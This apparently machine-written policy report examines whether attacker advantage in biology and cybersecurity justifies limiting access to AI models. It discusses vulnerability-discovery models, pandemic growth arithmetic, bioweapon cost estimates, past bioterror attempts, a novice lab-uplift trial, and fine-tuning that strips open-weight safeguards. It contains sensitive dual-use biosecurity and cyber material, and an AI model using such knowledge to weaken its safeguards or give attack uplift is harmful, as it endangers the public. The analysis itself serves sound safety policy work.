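# Attacker Advantage in Biology and Cybersecurity as Grounds for Restricting AI Distribution

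## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) models that write software or answer questions about biology can help both attackers, who mean to harm people, and defenders, who protect them. Some advocates of AI safety measures argue that attackers have a lasting advantage in biology and in parts of cybersecurity, and that giving defenders the same models will not offset it. They conclude that developers or governments should limit the distribution of the most capable models. Distribution here means who can obtain or use a model, which may be anyone who downloads it, anyone who pays for a service, only people in some countries, or only people the developer has vetted.

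The argument for restriction answers the charge that safety rules leave AI in few hands. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI, describes one version of this charge. Opponents of export controls on AI chips say that the controls would concentrate power and make a one-world government possible. According to the paper, the same opponents want American developers to keep publishing their models and see no security threat in this, because they believe AI helps defenders more than attackers. If that belief is true, wide access both spreads power and makes people safer, and no restrictions are needed. The case for restriction can accept that concentrated power is a drawback, but it has to show that wide access is worse for some capabilities.

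### Five premises

Written out, the argument needs all of the following:

1. In some domain, attacking is cheaper or faster than defending.
2. That gap lasts.
3. A capable AI model materially helps attackers.
4. Giving defenders the same model does not close the gap.
5. Limiting distribution keeps the capability from attackers at an acceptable cost.

People who reject the conclusion often accept several of the argument's premises. A virologist may agree that a new pathogen spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine, yet doubt that a chatbot gives a would-be attacker much uplift, meaning more success at a task than the person would have with other available tools. Someone else may accept all the claims about attackers but object that a ban in one country achieves little if an equally capable model is free to download from another.

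Hendrycks and colleagues make their case in a short passage on what they call the offense-defense balance. In biology, they write, cures and other defenses against an engineered pathogen take a long time to develop, and the agent copies itself in the meantime. Many viruses still have no cure. For cybersecurity, they confine the claim to critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems, which suffer from "patch lag". A patch is an update that removes a vulnerability (a software flaw that an attacker can use). Operators may leave one uninstalled for years or decades because the system cannot stop running, the company that wrote the software has gone out of business, or other equipment needs the old version. They exempt Google's Chrome browser, which receives frequent updates. They also cite a Cold War precedent, the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to intercept nuclear missiles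 on which the United States spent heavily without getting a defense that worked well enough.

From this they conclude that states should let a dual-use technology spread widely where defense has the advantage. In an offense-dominant domain, where attacking costs much less or works much faster than defending, states should limit the technology's spread if the harm can scale to a catastrophe. If the harm stays local, the matter is debatable. Offense dominance alone does not justify restriction, because it also describes plenty of ordinary crime, such as graffiti.

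The passage supports some premises much better than others. Patch lag is a concrete mechanism, and Hendrycks and colleagues take some care about where it applies, noting Chrome as an exception. The main evidence that AI helps biological attackers is that some models without safeguards already score above experts on virology benchmarks, but written tests are very different from laboratory work. The premise about defenders gets the least attention. Hendrycks and colleagues say that defenses would lag behind new threats, but in this passage they do not ask how much of that lag the same AI might remove. The rival program, defensive acceleration, depends on AI reducing that lag, and would speed up protective technologies without restricting access to AI.

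### A cost ratio, and whose costs

Scholars of war had the idea of an offense-defense balance long before anyone applied it to software. The political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance in 1998 as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed, and their definition is widely used. If an invader must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1 and favors defense. The same ratio works for attacks with other goals, such as stealing data.

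The ratio is always specific to a particular contest. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, define it relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, and they prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance rather than "the" balance. A criminal gang that wants ransom from any hospital can attack a thousand of them and ignore the 990 that keep it out. A government that wants to switch off the power in one particular city has to get into one company's control systems, and that company can spend its whole security budget on keeping the government out. Because cyberattacks differ this much, a general claim that cybersecurity favors attackers or defenders does not describe either case.

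Between two rival states there are two balances between attack and defense, one for each direction of attack, and improving one can worsen the other. A state that learns to shield its own population from a pathogen also loses one reason not to use it as a weapon, the fear that it would spread back. Terrorism is simpler because the public is always the defender. That is probably why the argument for restricting AI is clearest when the attacker is a small group or a lone individual, and why Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the balance in a section on terrorism.

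A ratio of costs also leaves out time. The claim about engineered pathogens is mostly that the defense arrives late, however much anyone is willing to pay for it. One could count the delay as a cost by estimating the price of having the defense ready beforehand, but that estimate depends on whether the defender knows what to prepare for. This report uses "offense-dominant" both for attacks that are cheaper than the defense and for attacks that are faster than it.

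### Why more effort can favor attackers and then defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe, then working at Oxford, noticed that definitions based on a ratio such as 3:1 assume that if $3 million beats $1 million, then $6 million beats $2 million. This need not be true. A country that can afford to fortify only half its border gains little, since the enemy can go around the wall, but a country with twice the money may be nearly safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how the balance changes when both sides scale up together. This matters for AI because better tools for finding software flaws act like a larger budget for everyone who has them.

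Their model of cyberattacks concerns zero days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's makers and users do not yet know about. Suppose a system contains *N* flaws. The attacker spends effort *A* on looking for them and the defender spends effort *D*, in units that each buy one expected discovery. Each side finds its flaws at random, and no new flaws appear. The attacker's expected number of zero days is then

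min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

which is the number of flaws the attacker finds, multiplied by the share that the defender has missed. Take ten flaws and equal effort on both sides. At one unit each, the attacker expects 0.9 zero days. At five units each the figure is 2.5. At nine it is back to 0.9, and at ten it is zero. The cost ratio moves in the same way. Against a defender who spends five units, an attacker needs only two to expect one zero day; against a defender who spends nine, the attacker needs ten; beyond that no amount is enough.

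Two effects produce the hump. When both sides search only a little, they seldom find the same flaws, so more searching mostly gives the attacker flaws that the defender has not found. Once the defender has found nearly all the flaws, few remain for the attacker to find alone. Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same shape for ground invasions, where a thin defensive line is easier to break through than a full one.

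A simpler variant, made up here for illustration, gives the result as a probability. Suppose a system has *N* flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The probability that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is *p*(1 − *p*), so the probability that the attacker has at least one flaw the defender missed is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^*N*. The middle column of the table gives this probability for 20 flaws. The right-hand column also uses 20 flaws but assumes the defender repairs only 90% of the flaws it finds, which changes *p*(1 − *p*) to *p*(1 − 0.9*p*).

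| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker holds an open flaw, if the defender repairs everything it finds | Attacker holds an open flaw, if the defender repairs 90% of what it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 0.9 | 85% | 98% |
| 0.99 | 18% | 90% |

With perfect repair the attacker's chances rise and then fall, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe, but with 90% repair they rise and stay up. The favorable result for defenders depends entirely on the assumption that a flaw, once found, is fixed everywhere at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe build in this assumption by counting only zero days. A flaw that both sides know is no longer a zero day, so it drops out of the attacker's total even if half the world's machines still run the old version.

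Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, accept the scaling result for firms like Google, which hunt for flaws in their own software and can fix what they find. They argue that it has little bearing on "trailing-edge" organizations, which run old software and have few security staff. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. In their account, such firms have been safe so far mainly because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets, and AI removes that scarcity.

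Defenders also have a limited capacity to repair flaws. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models a company's security team as a queue, in which the backlog stays under control only while findings arrive more slowly than the team can deal with them. New code keeps adding flaws, so the findings never run out. Faghani also simulates a network of 260 systems, in which open flaws make it easier for a break-in to spread. When AI sped up discovery eightfold in a network built around a few hubs, an index of overall risk was 0.66 with repair capacity doubled, 0.83 with the links between systems weakened by 60%, and 0.62 with both. The paper's abstract claims that isolating systems from one another can do more than faster repair in networks of this kind, but these figures show the opposite. Faghani chose the parameters rather than measuring them in real companies, so the sizes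 of these effects mean little. The queue condition is harder to dismiss, and *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), which models attackers as a population that grows for as long as a flaw stays open, also concludes that finding and patching are separate bottlenecks for the defender.

Giving everyone a better tool for finding flaws can make well-run software safer and leave a water utility worse off. In that case, the premise that giving defenders the same model does not close the gap with attackers is true of some defenders and false of others, even at the same time and within cybersecurity alone.

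The table assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If they run the same model over the same code, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favors the defender. If the overlap is complete, the attacker never holds a flaw that the defender does not know about, at any level of effort. It still matters who looks first and who can act on what they find. For these reasons, Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-run effect of automated discovery ambiguous, and say that it would decisively favor defense in the long run if defenders could find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

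Garfinkel and Dafoe do not claim that the attacker's advantage rises and then falls in every contest as both sides spend more. For it to fall, a defender with enough money must be able to cover every route of attack. Missile defense probably doesn't meet this condition. If the defender launches one interceptor at each missile and stops it 80% of the time, then on average two missiles out of ten get through, or twenty out of a hundred, so matching the attacker's spending never brings the number down. Garfinkel and Dafoe list attacks with pathogens among the cases for future work. Their result therefore doesn't show which side has the advantage in biology, and anyone who wants to apply it there has to say what covering every route would mean.

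### The objection that the balance rarely shifts

The argument assumes that technology can greatly shift the balance between attack and defense. Maxwell Tabarrok has argued from historical data that it seldom does. War deaths per capita show no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, although weapons advanced from swords to guided missiles. The price of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, and hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no visible rise in biological attacks. Tabarrok tentatively explains this by noting that every attacker is also a defender. An invading country must defend the territory it takes, and hackers have secrets of their own, so a technology that makes attack easier also makes each side more vulnerable. On this view, the burden of proof lies with those who say that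 AI will be different.

A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, grants that people throw the concept around carelessly and then attacks the measure. War deaths do not track the balance. Theorists expect more wars when offense is strong, but they also expect longer ones when defense is strong, and the First World War, a defender's war, killed enormous numbers. Territory might be a better guide, and there the trend is plain: four states now control about 30% of the world's land. The reply also points out that the deadliest wars have become deadlier. Conflicts that killed more than 100 people in every 100,000 worldwide do not appear in the record before 1600 and have occurred several times a century since. (A reader answered that wars now involve more of the planet at once, which would raise the global rate even if each war were no worse for the countries fighting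 it.)

The reply's most useful point is about duration. It discusses a hostile AI seizing power, and observes that if a society is conquered during a brief period of offensive advantage, a later return to balance doesn't help it. The same applies to pathogens. If vaccine makers catch up after five years, they are too late to prevent an epidemic released in the third. "The gap lasts" should therefore mean only that the gap lasts long enough for somebody to use it to cause irreversible harm. This weaker reading makes the premise easier to defend but also weakens the conclusion, since a gap of a few years supports a restriction of only a few years.

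Tabarrok's explanation also seems to fit states better than the attackers whom Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind. A state has territory and a population to lose. A small group that expects to die in its own attack has nothing to defend, so the mechanism that is supposed to keep the balance steady doesn't apply to it. Only the objection's observation about biology survives. Tools have become vastly cheaper while attacks have stayed very rare, which suggests that something other than access to technology has held attackers back, perhaps a lack of skill or the small number of people who want to attack. AI could matter a great deal if the limit is skill, but much less if it is motive.

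*A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* gives another reason to expect small shifts, using an analogy with oil. If the price of oil doubles from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics maker who can switch to vegetable oil at $150 pays only 50% more, so the doubling is an upper limit on the damage. Similarly, when one kind of attack becomes cheaper, defenders can change how they protect themselves, so the overall balance shifts less than the cost of that attack does. The argument holds to the extent that defenders have something to switch to. A company can take an old machine off the internet. A population exposed to a new virus has substitutes such as masks and clean air, and much of the dispute over biology is about how well they work.

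### Forms of restriction

"Limiting distribution" covers several quite different measures, and the premise about acceptable cost has to be judged separately for each.

A developer can withhold a model's weights, which are its trained parameters. With open weights, anyone can download the model, run it and alter it. A closed model runs on computers belonging to its developer or a cloud provider, who can monitor how people use it and block them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum between the two, with conditionally gated releases in the middle, and holds that open weights favor attackers and that nobody can recall them. The permanence matters more for policy than the advantage to attackers, because a developer who withholds a model can still release it later but cannot undo a release.

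A developer can also keep a model available but train it to refuse some requests. On a closed model, monitoring backs up these refusals. On an open-weight model they are fragile, because users can train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect, but accepts that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with very little computing power. It proposes using safeguards in the model as one layer among several. Its concession weakens the hope that a model can be published for everyone and still be kept from attackers.

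Tiered access, or vetting users, gives approved users capabilities that the public version of a model refuses to provide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions limiting certain products in cybersecurity and biological research to vetted organizations, and says that the future balance between attack and defense in cybersecurity depends partly on choices about access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) outlines three levels of access for cybersecurity. Makers of major operating systems and security products would get the full model with minimal safeguards. Other trusted defenders, such as smaller operators of critical infrastructure, would get partial access. Everyone else would get a baseline version without capabilities useful for both attack and defense. More defenders could move to higher levels as existing flaws are repaired.

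Governments can use export control to decide which countries receive chips, models or services. Hendrycks and colleagues propose three measures, the first of which is for states to know where high-end chips are and stop smuggling. The other two are protecting model weights from theft and getting AI companies to detect and block malicious use, much as firms that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences.

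The narrowest measure removes one capability from a model and allows the rest to be released. Data filtering does this by removing hazardous material before training, so a developer could in principle publish the weights of a model that has little knowledge of dangerous pathogens but remains good at everything else. If it works, it avoids most of the objection that restricting AI concentrates power. It suits biology better than cybersecurity, because dangerous biology is a fairly separate body of knowledge, while finding a flaw to exploit it takes nearly the same skill as finding it to fix it.

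These measures burden different people. Under tiered access, the strongest tools go first to the large software companies that Murphy and Stone regard as already able to defend themselves. A small firm with an old server and no security staff stays on the public version. It may still benefit, because its suppliers find and fix more flaws, but only if it installs the patches.

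## A pandemic virus against a vaccine program: why biology is said to favor attackers

Advocates of restriction most often use the example of a contagious virus. An attacker has to release it only once, while defenders have to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture billions of doses and deliver them to every country. If the example holds, it supports the first two premises of the argument, that attacking is cheaper or faster than defending and that this advantage lasts.

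In August 2025 Casey Aveggio and three colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organization, published a paper that describes five asymmetries between attackers and defenders. According to the summary in Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), four of them favor attackers. Pathogens spread faster than anyone can produce countermeasures. Making a pathogen costs less than defending against it. An attacker picks one pathogen, while defenders must prepare for all of them. An attacker can fail many times, while defenders must not fail once. The fifth asymmetry, access to tools and knowledge, favors defenders, though perhaps not for long.

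Aveggio and colleagues conclude that biology currently favors offense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the claim but attributes it to a single study. Turner also describes the five asymmetries only qualitatively, so a count of four to one doesn't show which side has the advantage. One large asymmetry could outweigh the other four.

Most of the list is older than the current debate. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) already cited the speed of microbes and the attacker's wide choice of targets, and added that safety constrains only the defender. A vaccine has to be safe enough to give to millions of healthy people, which is why trials take months.

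### A virus that doubles every five days

Suppose that 100 people have caught a new virus by the day scientists identify it, and that the total doubles every five days. After 100 days it has doubled twenty times, to about 105 million (100 × 2^20). The calculation doesn't account for the shrinking number of people left to infect, but this makes little difference so far because 105 million is little more than 1% of the world's population. It also doesn't account for everything people do to slow the spread, which can make the total much smaller.

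COVID-19 shows how long a vaccine takes when governments treat it as an emergency. Scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. A volunteer received the first trial dose of Moderna's vaccine on 16 March, 65 days later. Britain authorized the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, 326 days after the genome came out, and began vaccinating the public the following week. No earlier vaccine against a new disease had been developed nearly as fast. Work on the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS had already shown researchers which part of the virus to target. Even so, the world took until late April 2021 to administer its first billion doses.

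The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the 326 days to 100. Its 100 Days Mission, which the G7 governments backed in 2021, counts the days until a vaccine is ready for its first authorization and for manufacturing at scale. Roger Brent, Greg McKelvey and Jason Matheny, two of whom work with RAND, go further and call for the ability to vaccinate eight billion people within 100 days. The Genetic Literacy Project summarizes their article in *The threat of biological conflict is rising. Are we prepared?* (2024). They describe the coronavirus as "an unthinking adversary" and expect worse from people who design a pathogen on purpose.

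The table applies the same formula to different doubling times, always starting from 100 infections. A longer doubling time can represent a less contagious virus or the same virus after people have taken measures against it.

| Doubling time | Infections after 100 days (CEPI's target) | Infections after 326 days (COVID-19) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 105 million | more than the world's population |
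| 10 days | 102,400 | more than the world's population |
| 20 days | 3,200 | 8 million |
| 30 days | about 1,000 | about 190,000 |

If infections double every five days, a vaccine that arrives on CEPI's schedule comes after the virus has spread widely. If production, delivery and the immune response take another 15 days, infections double three more times, to about 840 million. If infections double every 20 days, the same vaccine arrives when a few thousand people have caught the virus, whereas the 326-day wait would have allowed 8 million infections. A fast vaccine therefore helps most when something else has already slowed the spread. Early detection also helps, because every five days of warning halves the total in the top row.

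The actual pandemic grew far more slowly than the formula predicts. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that about 1,700 people in Wuhan had fallen ill by 12 January 2020, when the Chinese authorities had confirmed only a few dozen cases. Doubling every five days, 1,700 becomes 1.8 billion in 100 days. By 20 April, 100 days after the genome came out, countries had confirmed about 2.4 million cases. Testing missed many infections, probably most, but far fewer than 1.8 billion people had caught the virus. Lockdowns, distancing and ordinary caution had kept the number down, at enormous expense. Britain authorized a vaccine more than seven months later.

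In 2003, health authorities contained SARS after about 8,000 cases without a vaccine, by finding and isolating the sick. This worked because people with SARS mostly passed it on after they were visibly ill. The same methods only slowed COVID-19, because people often infected others before they had symptoms. A virus can spread faster than a vaccine program can respond, but how much that matters depends on whether other defenses can limit an outbreak in the meantime. The main candidates are masks, clean air and earlier detection.

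Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, bases his case mainly on timing. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he writes that "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology". Agents spread by themselves, whereas people have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment across large populations very quickly. Unless the response is extremely fast, which he says it rarely is, much of the damage occurs before it takes effect. He allows that "future technological improvements could shift this balance in favor of defense" and wants AI to help bring them about, but until then he expects preventive safeguards to be the main line of defense.

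The allowance that defense might catch up makes the second premise conditional. Amodei does not estimate when that might happen. His argument would work equally well if it took five years or fifty, but the length of the gap determines how long a restriction can be justified.

Amodei's remedy is also narrower than the conclusion others draw from the same asymmetry. In this part of the essay he asks for companies to block dangerous output, for laws that begin with transparency and tighten as evidence of risk grows, and for investment in defenses such as air purification and rapid vaccines. He does not ask anyone to withhold models from the public. The blocking relies on a classifier, a separate program that checks a model's output, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without it. His safeguards therefore imply some limit on open weights for models that could help with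 such weapons, though he does not say so there. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so such a limit would cost it less than it would cost companies that publish theirs.

### Where the $100,000 comes from

To show the cost asymmetry, writers usually compare about $100,000 for recreating a dangerous virus with more than $1 billion for developing a vaccine. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a January 2024 RAND report by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, gives both figures. It describes the $100,000 as the lowest marginal cost for a university laboratory to resurrect a virus similar to smallpox, meaning the extra money spent by a laboratory that already has its building, equipment and trained staff.

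Their endnotes trace the figure to Canadian researchers who reconstructed horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, and whose own paper presents the result as a vaccine. The figure used for an attacker's budget therefore comes from scientists working openly on a medical product. The $1 billion comes from an article by Stanley Plotkin and two colleagues that proposed a global fund for vaccine development.

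The two figures measure different things. The virus figure is the extra expense of a single successful project that ends with a virus in a laboratory, while the vaccine figure covers years of work and ends with a product that doctors can give to patients. Smallpox is also an odd choice for the comparison, because vaccines against it have existed for more than two centuries and the United States keeps enough doses for its whole population. A defender facing smallpox would have to pay for more production and for delivery, but would not have to invent a vaccine.

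The $100,000 also leaves out most of what an attacker would have to pay for. The Canadian team took years to acquire its skills, and universities paid for that training. The figure also excludes failed attempts, since people publish the cost of the project that worked. A university laboratory can order materials in its own name, ask colleagues for advice and advertise for staff, but a terrorist who did any of these things would risk arrest. Working in secret slows every step and rules out much of the help that makes legitimate science cheap.

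Some articles about the RAND report drop its qualifications. *AI ramps up threat of low cost biological weapons* states that with guidance from AI, developing a biological weapon can cost as little as $100,000. Mouton and colleagues give that figure for a virus, which is not yet a weapon, and do not attribute any part of it to AI.

If these corrections raised the cost of the attack to a secret group a hundredfold, to $10 million, the vaccine would still cost a hundred times as much as the attack. But fewer people could afford the attack, and for a policy on distribution that number matters more than the ratio. Very few individuals have $10 million and a staff of trained biologists, and the few organizations that do are easier for the police to watch than a lone person with a modest grant.

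The ratio is also a poor guide to who wins. Governments can afford a billion dollars, and the price of a vaccine is trivial next to the nearly 15 million excess deaths that the World Health Organization attributes to the pandemic in 2020 and 2021. Cost hurts defenders mainly because it recurs. In describing the asymmetry, Turner stresses that stockpiles, factories and response staff cost billions every year, whether or not anybody attacks.

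The number of possible threats adds to the cost asymmetry. Turner counts more than 1,500 known human pathogens, to which an attacker might add engineered variants. At $1 billion each, vaccines for every known pathogen would cost about $1.5 trillion and still leave the engineered variants uncovered. That sum exaggerates the problem, because most of these pathogens could not cause a pandemic and because it assumes that defenders must prepare for each one separately. CEPI instead groups viruses by family, of which about 25 are known to infect humans, and supports prototype vaccines that manufacturers could adapt to a new member of a family. Early research on SARS and MERS served much the same purpose for COVID-19, though nobody had planned it.

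Garfinkel and Dafoe's condition is that a defender with enough money can cover every route of attack. Vaccines made one pathogen at a time probably never meet it, because an attacker can always choose a pathogen that nobody has prepared for. Prototype vaccines for whole virus families come closer. Defenses that work against any pathogen, such as disinfecting indoor air, come closest, because an attacker cannot get around them by picking another virus. The attacker's wide choice is therefore a serious problem mainly for defenses built on vaccines, provided that disinfecting the air works.

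The cheapest way to change the cost ratio between attack and defense may be to make attacks more expensive. Turner and Amodei both favor screening orders for synthetic DNA. Amodei notes that no US federal rule requires this screening, which he sees as a complement to safeguards on AI models.

### Attackers who tried and failed

History is the hardest test for the case that biology favors attackers, because some people with the motive and the means have tried and failed. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had money, laboratories and members with scientific training. In 1993 it released anthrax in the Kameido district of Tokyo and caused no known case of the disease. Mouton and colleagues write that its attack on the Tokyo subway with botulinum toxin, a poison that bacteria produce, failed because the cult did not understand the bacterium. In *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism*,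 Clarke (1999), who was then responsible for counterterrorism at the White House, mentions that the cult also failed in an attempt to use biological weapons against Americans in Japan. In March 1995 the cult turned to sarin, a nerve agent, and killed 14 people in the subway.

Aum's history only partly supports RAND's claim that attackers can tolerate failure better than defenders can. The cult failed repeatedly at biology, the police did not stop it, and it went on to attack by other means. But freedom to fail helps only an attacker who eventually succeeds, and Aum's biological program never did, despite resources that few terrorist groups can match.

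Other attackers have done little better. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant food with salmonella, making 751 people ill and killing nobody. In 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five people in an attack the FBI attributed to the government scientist Bruce Ivins. *Anthrax revisited* (2023) notes that two decades then passed without a comparable incident, while people kept describing the threat as constantly growing. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, says such attacks are very rare because of three technical barriers: finding a virus that could cause an epidemic, having the laboratory skill to make it, and carrying out the attack without being stopped.

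Righetti also estimates that, without help from more capable AI, there is a 0.15% chance each year that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus, with a range from 0.02% to 1.4%. If the rate stayed constant for fifty years, the total chance would be about 7%, with a range from 1% to 51%. Six subject experts and five practiced forecasters who reviewed the work arrived at a similar central figure, 0.1% a year. The estimate is largely judgment, because nobody has ever observed such an epidemic, and its range is wide enough to support either side in an argument about whether the threat is serious.

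Righetti's model counts against the claim that a single failure by defenders leads to catastrophe, because he gives a released virus about a 20% chance of causing an epidemic. In the other cases the outbreak dies out or health authorities contain it. Preventing every release may be impossible, but better detection and isolation would increase the share of releases that end early. When a release does cause an epidemic, his central estimate is 2.5 million deaths. Such a rare and deadly event is hard to weigh against the ordinary benefits of open technology.

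Amodei explains the scarcity of attacks by a mismatch between ability and motive. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and much to lose, and such people seldom want to kill strangers. Those who do want to usually lack the ability, and he worries that AI will give it to them. Righetti's figures do not obviously support the mismatch. He estimates that each year about 0.3 in a million people with a laboratory biology doctorate would try to make a virus, compared with about 0.03 in a million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. The lower rate may reflect how few people without the training would consider this method, and if so, it could rise if the method became easier. Righetti doubles the lower rate in his scenario with more capable AI.

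Amodei also responds to what he calls the best objection to his view, that bad actors may not want to use biology even when they can. A virus may infect the attacker and is hard to aim, and preparing an attack takes months of patience. In 1999, Clarke reported a version of this objection from skeptics who told him that biological weapons were too unpredictable to be a serious threat. Amodei answers that only one attacker needs to have the motive. He doubts that an attack would come as soon as one becomes possible, but sees a serious risk over a few years and millions of potential attackers.

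Unpredictability does deter states. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2023) argues that a global epidemic would not serve the political and military aims of most governments, although an accident in a weapons program, or a targeted attack that spread further than planned, could still cause one. It also says that denying states the capability may be impossible, since they have money and trained people, and recommends changing their incentives instead. Restricting who can use an AI model would do little to stop states. The restrictions would mainly matter for small groups that want mass death and have no scientists of their own, a narrow category that excludes even Aum, which had scientists.

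So far, the one asymmetry favoring defenders, access to tools and knowledge, seems to have outweighed the other four. Viruses spread quickly in 1995 too, and there were just as many pathogens to choose from, but Aum still could not make a working biological weapon. If so, the most important thing to measure is how much this asymmetry is eroding. Turner expects biotechnology to become cheaper and less centralized. *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion* (Del Castello and Willis, 2025) proposes tracking the change by asking experts how mature eight biotechnologies are now and will soon be, then estimating how far each lowers the barriers for groups outside governments. Separate experiments are needed to test whether AI lowers the same barriers.

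### Why sarin fits the argument less well

The argument about time does not apply to chemical weapons, because a nerve agent does not copy itself. It endangers only the people who breathe or touch it, and the number of victims stops growing once rescuers have cleared the area. Even with no response for 100 days, a sarin attack would not grow from 100 victims to 105 million. Judged by results alone, chemical weapons might still seem the more urgent reason to restrict AI, because sarin killed people in the Tokyo subway and the anthrax and botulinum toxin that the cult had released in the city did not.

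To hurt a thousand times as many people with a chemical agent, an attacker needs far more of it and many more places to release it, which raises the cost and the risk of discovery. States have therefore carried out the large chemical massacres, such as Iraq's attacks on Iran and on its own citizens, which Clarke mentions alongside Aum. With a contagious virus, though, the first release can be small because the virus then spreads from person to person.

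Chemical weapons are difficult to defend against because they act quickly. *Graphene-Based Sensors and Biosensors Fabricated via Pulsed Laser Deposition* (2026) explains that most take effect within seconds or minutes, while biological agents may incubate for days or weeks. There may be no time to treat someone exposed to a nerve agent. A chemical attack can therefore be much cheaper to carry out than to prevent, which makes it offense-dominant in terms of cost. But the harm usually stays local, so chemical terrorism mostly belongs with the cases that Hendrycks and colleagues call debatable.

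Some biological agents also don't spread from person to person. Anthrax normally doesn't, and botulinum toxin is a poison produced by a bacterium. An attack with either could kill many people, but the number exposed is fixed when the attack ends, and the incubation period of anthrax gives doctors some time to find those people and treat them with antibiotics. The useful distinction for the argument is between agents that spread from person to person and agents that don't, which doesn't match the usual division into chemical and biological weapons.

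Policy often groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, set out a research agenda for all four and say that AI's dual uses complicate the usual view of the balance between attack and defense. A single category is convenient for a defense ministry, which has to prepare for every kind of weapon, but it is a poor basis for deciding what an AI model may tell the public. The strongest reason for withholding knowledge about a contagious virus is that the harm keeps growing until the defense arrives, and that reason doesn't apply to a nerve agent.

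## What AI adds for a would-be biological attacker: the 2025 laboratory trial and other measurements

If Aum Shinrikyo failed because it lacked practical skill, then whether a capable AI model materially helps biological attackers depends largely on whether it can supply that skill. Only one large experiment has tested this with people working in a real laboratory.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to learn the techniques for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers, most of them at the nonprofit Active Site, randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use search engines, YouTube and online textbooks but no AI. The other 77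 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological answers.

The participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus not known to cause disease, and measuring genetic material. Hong and colleagues treated the middle three as the core of the work. They told participants what to achieve but not how, and left them to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The judges did not know which group had produced each sample.

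Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but chance could explain each of these differences. The largest advantage was in keeping cells alive, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (80% to 63%) and unlikely to be due to chance. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner.

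Success rates miss partial progress, so the researchers also counted how many people reached each of 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, a range that includes both a reduction of about a quarter and more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the comparison they had planned in advance.

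### What nine successes can show

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%. The AI group's lower completion rate is therefore not evidence that AI doesn't help novices or that it makes them worse.

Hong and colleagues calculated how often a trial of this size would detect a real effect. If AI doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. If AI tripled the odds, raising the success rate to about 17%, the trial would still have missed the effect more than a quarter of the time. An effect of that size would matter a great deal to anyone worried about millions of potential attackers.

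The trial is much better at ruling out very large effects. The researchers planned it on the assumption that about 40% of the AI group, or 31 people, would complete the core tasks, but only four did. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, found that other informed people also expected far more successes. Before the results were out, they surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, with medians of 40% and 30%.

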